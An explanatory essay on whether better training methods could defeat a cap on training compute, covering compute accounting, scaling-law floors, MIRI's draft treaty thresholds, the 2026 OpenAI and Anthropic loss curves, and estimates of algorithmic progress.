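# Theoretical limits on training efficiency at a fixed compute budget

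## What a fixed training budget is and what would count as a limit

Training efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. It rises when researchers find better training methods or assemble better data, so AI models can improve even if the computation used to train each one stays the same. Learning theorists have long asked how far this can go, and the question has recently become practical because several groups have proposed caps on the computation used to train a single model. Such a cap limits capability only to the extent that better methods cannot make up for the missing computation.

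### Training a language model and counting the computation

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, a training program runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this process in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor, since anything that predicts text well can also store it in few bits. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts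 more likely.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. To process one token a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change requires a pass back through the network that costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence the usual estimate, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

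training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 80 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The same budget could also train a model with 160 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, but the three models would not perform equally well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which for this budget gives about 89 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. So even the division of a budget between model size and data is part of the training method.

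The estimate leaves out the computation that relates distant tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the parameters used. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate attempts before they are scored. This takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and attempts that teach the model nothing use as much compute as the rest.

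### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

Loss is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, the same as guessing among about seven equally likely tokens.

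Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress, but it is an incomplete measure. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity also varies with the data and with how a developer tokenizes text. He reads OpenAI's published curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A change of tokenizer may distort that comparison. But if his reading is even roughly right, a lower bound on loss is not the same as a limit on capability.

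A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of the training run. Researchers train a series of small models, record the loss of each, fit a curve and extend it. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where A, B, a and b are fitted constants and E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that advocates a halt to the most advanced AI development, draws attention to an assumption inside every such fit, namely that algorithms and data quality stay as they were. A scaling law forecasts what more compute would do for one recipe. It cannot forecast what a better recipe would do.

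Researchers measure gains in training efficiency with the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a new method reaches some loss with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an older reference method would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is 3, and the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to that reference. The figure means little without the reference method, the measure of performance and the size of run used for the comparison. Run size matters because some improvements help more in large runs than in small ones.

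Accounts of efficiency gains also differ in their units. Davidson and Houlden define a software "doubling" as a gain as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips. They estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two of these software doublings, because the better-trained model is also more useful. Adding orders of magnitude from accounts that use different units therefore gives a meaningless total.

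### The upward limit and the downward limit

People often conflate two limits. The upward limit is the most capability a fixed compute budget could ever yield, and the downward limit is the least compute that could ever produce a fixed capability.

In theory, the upward and downward limits both lie on a single curve, which plots the best capability any method could reach at each level of compute. The upward limit is the highest capability a given budget can reach, and the downward limit is the least compute that can reach a given capability. But all the evidence comes from particular places near the curve. If developers can now match a 2023 model with a hundredth of its compute, that is evidence about small budgets and modest capabilities. It does not follow that a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP can yield what 10²⁶ FLOP yields today. Similarly, training a small model on the output of a large one lets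 a developer approach the large model's capability with less compute, but offers no obvious way to surpass it.

The measured rate also depends on what is held fixed. For image recognition, Davidson and Houlden compare an OpenAI estimate made at a fixed level of capability, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months, with an Epoch AI estimate in which it doubled every 9. They suspect that part of the faster rate came from researchers using ever larger machines and finding the easy improvements at each new scale. Under a cap, those easy improvements would run out. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply their own forecast by 9/16. They grant that progress on truly fixed hardware might be slightly faster than the 16-month figure implies, since the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks as methods improve.

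The efficiency ceiling expresses the upward limit as a multiple, the largest compute-equivalent gain that any method could reach at a given budget. This gain has no finite value if a new method reaches a loss below the reference method's irreducible term, because no amount of compute would let the reference method match that loss. Estimating the ceiling therefore requires a reference method that could, in principle, reach the target loss.

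Several things might set these limits. Text is partly unpredictable, so no learner can reduce its loss below a certain level. A developer may also run out of data, or of tasks that can be scored reliably, and have no good use for its remaining compute. Finally, each capability requires some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden point out that nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. This shows that the minimum is above zero, but it could be just below what developers use today or a millionfold lower.

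Human learning efficiency is a different kind of candidate for the limit. People already achieve it, so the limit cannot be lower, but it could be higher, since nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible method. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### A draft treaty with a cap

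The most fully worked-out cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty to prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until researchers know how to do so safely. The treaty contains three thresholds, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps unchanged.

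| Threshold | FLOP in one run | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² | Developers must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Strict, post-training | 10²³ | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| Strict | 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run |

The post-training limit covers models that predate the treaty, many of which are publicly downloadable and cannot be recalled. Developers could not lower their FLOP count by using lower-precision arithmetic, since the total is the higher of the actual number of operations and its 16-bit equivalent. A body of technical staff could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

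The 80-billion-parameter model above would just fit under the strict threshold. MIRI puts the cost of a run of that size at around a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues class as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other treaty proposals, whose thresholds range from 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A much looser cap might hardly restrict training at all. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

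Scher and colleagues doubt that fixed compute thresholds will be enough by themselves. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and another that the transformer architecture, which underlies today's language models, alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. At a factor of three per year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the original methods, and after a little over four years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. The draft therefore also requires states to control or prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI markedly more capable or markedly cheaper to train, along with work on training outside monitored facilities and on better AI chips. Runs above the monitored threshold could use only techniques from an approved list.

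MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods people discover illegally afterwards. The downward limit determines how badly the second bet could fail. A reader who commented on MIRI's explanation guessed, without giving an argument, that 10²⁰ FLOP might suffice, which a single high-end chip can perform in about a day. If that were true, no inspectorate could enforce a threshold low enough to matter.

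### What the budget leaves uncounted

A cap on training compute counts the FLOP that go into one model. Developers use compute for much else besides.

Developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple model in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. Under that model, the same researchers with ten times the experiment compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. Tadepalli takes his analysis as a reason to regulate research compute as well. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At MIRI's price, that would pay for some ten thousand runs at the strict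 threshold, although part of the money goes to serving customers. Unlike a bare FLOP cap, the draft treaty treats a large search over training settings as a training run, and its research rules would forbid many experiments outright. Outsiders also know little about how a developer divides its compute, which is one reason why Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the figures that should be made public.

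It is less clear whether generating training data counts toward the budget. If an existing model of 80 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens for a new model to learn from, generating them takes about 2 × N × D, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what training the new model would take. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. Generating text with a finished model doesn't optimize any parameters, so on a plain reading that computation doesn't count. The older model may have taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train before the treaty began, and the new model would get some of the benefit of that compute.

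A training budget also leaves out the compute used to run the finished model. Many systems do better when they run longer on a problem, and the draft lets people keep running existing models in monitored facilities. Two models with identical training budgets can therefore perform very differently if one owner can run its model on a problem for an hour and the other for only a minute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and list better use of compute at run time among the innovations that would most endanger their scheme.

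### Leaders and followers under one budget

A cap also raises questions about competition. Suppose two developers are each limited to the same training compute C, but the leader has the most efficient methods known and the follower has older ones. If the leader's compute-equivalent gain over a reference method at budget C is 30 and the follower's is 10, the follower is in the position of a developer with the leader's methods and roughly a third of the leader's compute. As the leader nears the efficiency ceiling, does the ratio of the leader's gain to the follower's shrink towards one? If so, do their models' capabilities become similar?

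How far a follower can fall behind the leader depends on how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 60, the leader can at most double its efficiency, and a follower that learned nothing new would never trail by more than a factor of six. If it is 10,000, the same follower could end up a thousandfold behind, and the limit would not stop the gap from growing for a long time. A ratio of effective compute also does not translate directly into a difference in ability. A factor of three might separate two nearly identical models, or a model that can complete a task from one that cannot.

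If everyone obeyed the draft treaty's approved list, leader and follower would have to use the same techniques in monitored runs. Under a cap on FLOP alone, developers would compete mainly on methods, and each would have good reason to keep its own secret. Developers could also have unequal amounts of compute that the cap doesn't count. A leader with more chips for experiments might find the next improvement sooner, even though neither side would be allowed to train a larger model than the other.

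## Estimating the lowest reachable loss and how far models are from it

Even the best possible predictor would have some loss on ordinary text, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. The average of this unavoidable loss over a kind of text is that text's entropy. A model's average loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so every measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy. Researchers have estimated how far the entropy lies below measured losses by having people guess text and by extrapolating scaling laws to infinite size.

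### Shannon's guessing experiment

Claude Shannon made the classic estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He took passages from a book, reduced them to 27 symbols (the letters and the space), and had a person guess each letter until they got it right. Given about a hundred letters of preceding text, the person guessed 80 out of 100 letters correctly on the first try.

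To turn guesses into entropy, Shannon imagined that the guesser had an identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Someone could then send the twin a list of numbers in place of the passage: one try for this letter, one for the next, four for the one after. The twin could recover the whole text from the list, so the list must carry at least as much information as the text. Write q₁ for the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ for the share that took two, and so on. The entropy, in bits per letter, is then at most

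−(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

Shannon derived a lower bound from the same shares. When the guesser saw no preceding text, the lower and upper bounds were about 3.2 and 4.0 bits per letter (one bit is 0.69 nats). With a hundred letters of context, they fell to 0.6 and 1.3.

The lower bound is guaranteed only if the guesser always tries the likeliest letter first, and Shannon's subjects, who were people who knew English well, may not always have done so. More context would also lower the estimate. A reader who remembers the previous chapter can guess a name that someone shown only one line can't, and today's models take in far more than a hundred letters. The true entropy could therefore be below 0.6 bits.

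### The Chinchilla law and its refit

Researchers can also estimate the floor by fitting a scaling law and reading off its irreducible loss, E. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and arrived at

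L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They took the 1.69 nats per token to be the entropy of natural text.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered them from the positions of the points in a published chart. The published constants fitted the recovered points badly. The error margins were also far too narrow: by Besiroglu's reckoning, margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The new fit was

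L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

For the earlier example of a model with 80 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the two formulas work out as follows.

| Nats per token | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from finite parameters | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.96 |
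| Reducible loss | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The predicted losses differ by about 2 percent, which hardly matters for planning a training run, but the estimated distance to the lowest reachable loss shrinks by more than a third. Both teams used essentially the same experiments, so the difference comes entirely from how they fitted the curve.

At four characters per token, which is typical of English, the floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token convert to roughly 0.61 and 0.66 bits per character, both just inside the lower end of Shannon's range. I would not rely on this agreement, because at 4.5 characters per token the Chinchilla floor drops to 0.54 bits, and web pages with capitals and punctuation differ from a book without them.

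### Why the floor is hard to pin down

E describes models of infinite size, but all the data come from finite ones. Within the range of the data, a lower floor with a gentler slope can look almost exactly like a higher floor with a steeper slope. Suppose a team has runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP whose losses follow a curve with a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.155. A curve with a floor of 1.50 and an exponent of about 0.116 can match it at both ends of that range and differ by only 0.01 nats in the middle. Random variation between runs could easily hide that difference, yet by 10²⁶ FLOP the curves are 0.09 nats apart. More runs of the same size would help only a little. The team would need much larger runs, which a training-compute cap would rule out.

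Even a perfect fit would give the floor for only one corpus. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of the company's internal code. That is far below Hoffmann's estimated floor of 1.69, because code is more predictable than the mixture of web pages, books and other material that DeepMind used. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) quotes a loss of 4.36 for GPT-3, but that figure can't be compared directly with GPT-3.5's 0.99, because the test sets are different and some researchers report loss in bits and others in nats.

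Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a million characters into 250,000 tokens and another cuts them into 220,000. A model that uses the first tokenizer and has a loss of 1.90 nats per token has a total loss of 475,000 nats. An equally good model that uses the second has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is 2.16 nats. Dividing the total by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text, makes the losses comparable. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for an open model-building project's evaluation software, describes one such method. The software assigns each token's loss to the bytes of the original document and reports bits per byte, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared on the same text.

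The fitted irreducible loss, E, also depends on the family of models. If every model in a series has a context of at most 2,000 tokens, none can use information from further back, however many parameters it has, and a curve fitted to the series will include the resulting extra loss in E. E is therefore best read as the limit of a particular recipe on a particular test, which may be higher than the entropy of the text.

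### Distance to the floor at different budgets

If a developer always divides its budget sensibly between parameters and data, the Chinchilla law reduces to a formula in training compute C alone. Gundlach and colleagues use this version:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the exponent times 24 is −3.72, and 10^−3.72 is about 0.00019. Multiplying that by 1070 gives a reducible loss of 0.20 nats.

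| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 10²³ | 0.29 | 1.99 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70, a reduction of about 30 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155) times as much compute, or about 90 times.

These multiples depend heavily on the exponent. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 had an exponent of about 0.057. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute would remove only 12 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss would take about 190,000 times the compute. Much of the change between the 2020 and 2022 laws came from how researchers counted parameters and from the small size of the earlier models, so a large revision of the exponent does not necessarily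 mean that training methods have improved.

The lowest reachable loss does not by itself determine the limit on training efficiency. In the table, perfect prediction at 10²⁴ FLOP would lower the loss only from 1.90 to 1.70, or about 11 percent. But a method that halved the reducible loss at that budget would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 90. Halving it again would raise the gain to nearly 8,000, and the gain grows without bound as the loss approaches 1.70. Finding the efficiency limit would require knowing how close to 1.70 any learner can get with 10²⁴ FLOP, which cannot be inferred from a curve fitted to existing methods.

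### What a better method does to the curve

A new method can change any of the three constants in the formula. Lowering the multiplier from 1070 to 749 reduces the reducible loss by 30 percent at every budget, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for runs of any size. Raising the exponent is a scale-dependent improvement, because the gain grows with the size of the run. For example, if a new method matches the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP but has an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.155, its gain at a larger budget C is (C/10²⁰)^(0.20/0.155 − 1). A method may also lower the floor, perhaps by letting the model use more context. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain in each case.

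| Size of run (FLOP) | Multiplier falls to 749 | Exponent rises to 0.20 | Floor falls from 1.70 to 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | 14.5 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 55 | 88 |

In tests at 10²² FLOP, the change of multiplier would rank first by a wide margin. At 10²⁴ the change of exponent has overtaken it, and at 10²⁶ the lower floor is the most valuable. At 10²⁸ the last column would have no finite entry, because the new method's loss would have dropped below 1.70.

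Under a compute cap, a developer gets only the gain a method gives at the cap. A better exponent is then worth a fixed multiple, just as a better multiplier is, and the developer never reaches the much larger gains projected for bigger runs. The cap also makes the gain hard to forecast. A team that has measured a method only in small experiments, to save compute, has to extrapolate its gain to the full budget, and an error of a few hundredths in the exponent can change the estimate severalfold.

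### The loss curves of late 2026

If the best models were close to the lowest reachable loss, their losses should be levelling off. For years outsiders could not check this, because leading developers kept their losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published the losses of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

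METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the acceleration at four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

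The earlier slope of 0.022 averages over two very different stretches. Most of the fall came in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, still had a loss of about 0.904. A floor fitted to OpenAI's models at the end of 2025 might reasonably have been near 0.9, which within a year would have proved at least 0.14 nats too high. So a plateau in a company's losses is poor evidence of a floor. The company may only have put its effort elsewhere, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks happened while reinforcement learning had most of the attention.

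Does the recent fall reveal how far away the floor is? Hardly, since nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that Pachocki concedes this, and that he expects small drops in loss to bring very large gains in intelligence as models near the floor. The uncertainty has a large effect on any estimate of efficiency. Suppose the exponent of 0.155 also held for this code, which is itself a guess. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would then correspond to these increases in effective compute:

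| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 6-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 60-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 2,400-fold |

The measurements are the same in every row. Only the assumed floor differs, and it turns a modest improvement into an enormous one.

The line METR drew cannot continue for long. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, which is impossible because code has some entropy. The fall must slow down before then, but we can't tell from the series when.

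Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, not their levels, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, though it is less distinct than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

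### Explaining the break in OpenAI's curve

The most dramatic reading is that pretraining research really did speed up in 2026. Pachocki leans this way. According to 杨, Pachocki says AI systems have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027. Anthropic's curve has a similar but weaker bend, which gives this reading some support because a mishap specific to OpenAI would not have affected Anthropic.

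A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, which appeared at about the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used chips it had already accumulated. The timing is possible, since gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates are that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't insist that the account is true but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

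If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either of METR's slopes. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's models would reach that range in about five or six months at METR's recent rate, or in a year or slightly more at the long-run average.

The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from cl100k to o200k, and that the chart may not correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to pack more text into each token, which raises the loss per token of an equally good model. Without a correction, the flat stretch around 2024 would hide some of the progress made then. But this would not produce the steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed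 tokenizers again in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz himself doubts that an artefact explains the shape.

Ord's more specific worry is that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might predict OpenAI's code better without being better at much else. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of 19 reasoning models' base models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for their tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and his main result hardly changed when he swapped one kind for another. All 19 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the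 test doesn't cover the models on OpenAI's chart. Still, his results make it less likely that training on more code explains the whole break.

I think delayed scaling explains a good part of the break, because OpenAI's curve was unusually flat beforehand, while Anthropic's was not and bends less. But the published data don't show how much of the fall would have occurred at a fixed budget, which is what matters under a cap. Raschka points out that a plot of the same losses against training FLOP is missing. If the 2026 models lay on the same line as their predecessors in that plot, the improvement would have come from more compute, and a cap would have prevented it. If they lay well below the line, better methods would have caused the improvement, and a cap would not have stopped it. gw's account involves both more compute and better methods, since two years of accumulated research is an improvement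 in method even when it arrives all at once.

### Equal losses and unequal models

METR also looked for the early 2026 break in broader measures of capability, but found it in neither its own index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from reasoning at length before giving a final answer. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of reasoning until 2026 and more in text prediction since, which would explain why their overall ability rose steadily while their loss did not fall steadily.

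Kaplan makes a related objection to using loss as a limit, and his comparison of models is the clearest evidence on the matter. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index. For the OpenAI models, oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

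GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and still scored well below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, but their scores rose by less, from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

He also objects that a developer could shift the loss by changing the composition of its training or the format of the test. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would put more into reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling possibly "a more dangerous path". To show how easily a developer could game a loss limit, Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. It would have infinite loss on any text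 containing a Z, however capable it was.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve while their loss stays the same, using the same open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on the Epoch index to its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (range 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity would at best halve the rate of progress if his result carries over to the leading closed models. He is not confident that it does.

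His estimate holds loss fixed but lets compute vary, so it does not measure progress at a fixed budget. Developers may well have used more compute for reinforcement learning each year, in which case some of the 6.9 points came from extra FLOP that a cap on total training compute would forbid. If anything, I expect the figure to overstate the gains from better methods alone after pretraining. On the other hand, developers who could no longer lower their loss would try harder to improve everything else.

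### What a floor under loss would cap

If someone did establish the entropy of a large body of text beyond doubt, that entropy would be the lowest loss that better pretraining could reach on the text. A developer whose model reached it would gain nothing more by learning to predict the text. This limit is real, but it covers only the prediction of that text.

The remaining improvements could still matter. Gundlach and colleagues show how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For a difference of 0.10 nats, the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP in the worked example, the observer would need about 27 tokens, or a sentence or two. For 0.01 nats, it would need about 265 tokens, less than a page. Small differences per token add up over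 the long texts that people often want from a model.

We also cannot predict which abilities models will gain from the last few hundredths of a nat. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, but they allow that some may arrive abruptly. Du (2024) compared pretraining loss with performance on English and Chinese tests and concluded that studying models with higher loss does not reveal everything that models with lower loss will be able to do. For example, OpenAI's models became able to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, and I know of no one who had predicted this from the losses of earlier models.

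The loss floor is defined for a fixed body of text, most of it written by people. Gundlach and colleagues limit their argument about diminishing returns to models that learn to predict such text, and they are unsure whether it extends to models that learn from reinforcement or from data they generate themselves. A chess program that perfectly predicted human moves would play only as well as the people it had studied, while one trained to win games could beat them all. For a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP, reaching the floor would therefore be a reason to move compute from text prediction to reinforcement learning or training on self-generated data.

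## Measuring how much efficiency has been gained at fixed compute

Researchers measure the improvement of training methods either by training models with old and new methods and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same result, or by collecting published models and fitting a trend to their performance over time. Side-by-side training isolates the effect of the method, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly do it with small models. Trend-fitting covers large models, but those differ in many ways besides release date. Estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group held fixed.

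### Early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained image classifiers published since 2012 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, which won the ImageNet recognition contest that year. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Davidson and Houlden take their 16-month doubling time from this measurement, which applies only to the downward limit.

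For language models the standard figure comes from a fitted trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered the losses of models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

L = E + (A/Nᵃ) × e^(−gt) + (B/Dᵇ) × e^(−ht)

Here t is the publication date in years, and g and h are the fitted rates at which progress shrinks the two reducible terms. In effect, a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues cite in the draft treaty.

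The formula assumes that g and h are the same for every size of model. It therefore treats a year of progress as equal for runs of 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fit cannot show whether progress depends on scale. Because the models also grew each year, the fit may attribute gains to the passage of time that came from larger compute budgets. In a 2025 note on selection bias, Parker Whitfill added that developers with better methods may choose to use more compute. A fit that doesn't measure the quality of methods will then confuse the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute.

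A newer and far higher estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year, including those from post-training. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of those two models used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent successor would look like a great advance by comparison. Even if the rate is right, it too bears only on the downward limit, since it describes how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that already exists.

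### Rebuilding the methods of a decade

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the gains experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho's trend implied that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If better methods produced that gain, removing them from a modern model should make training about 22,000 times less efficient.

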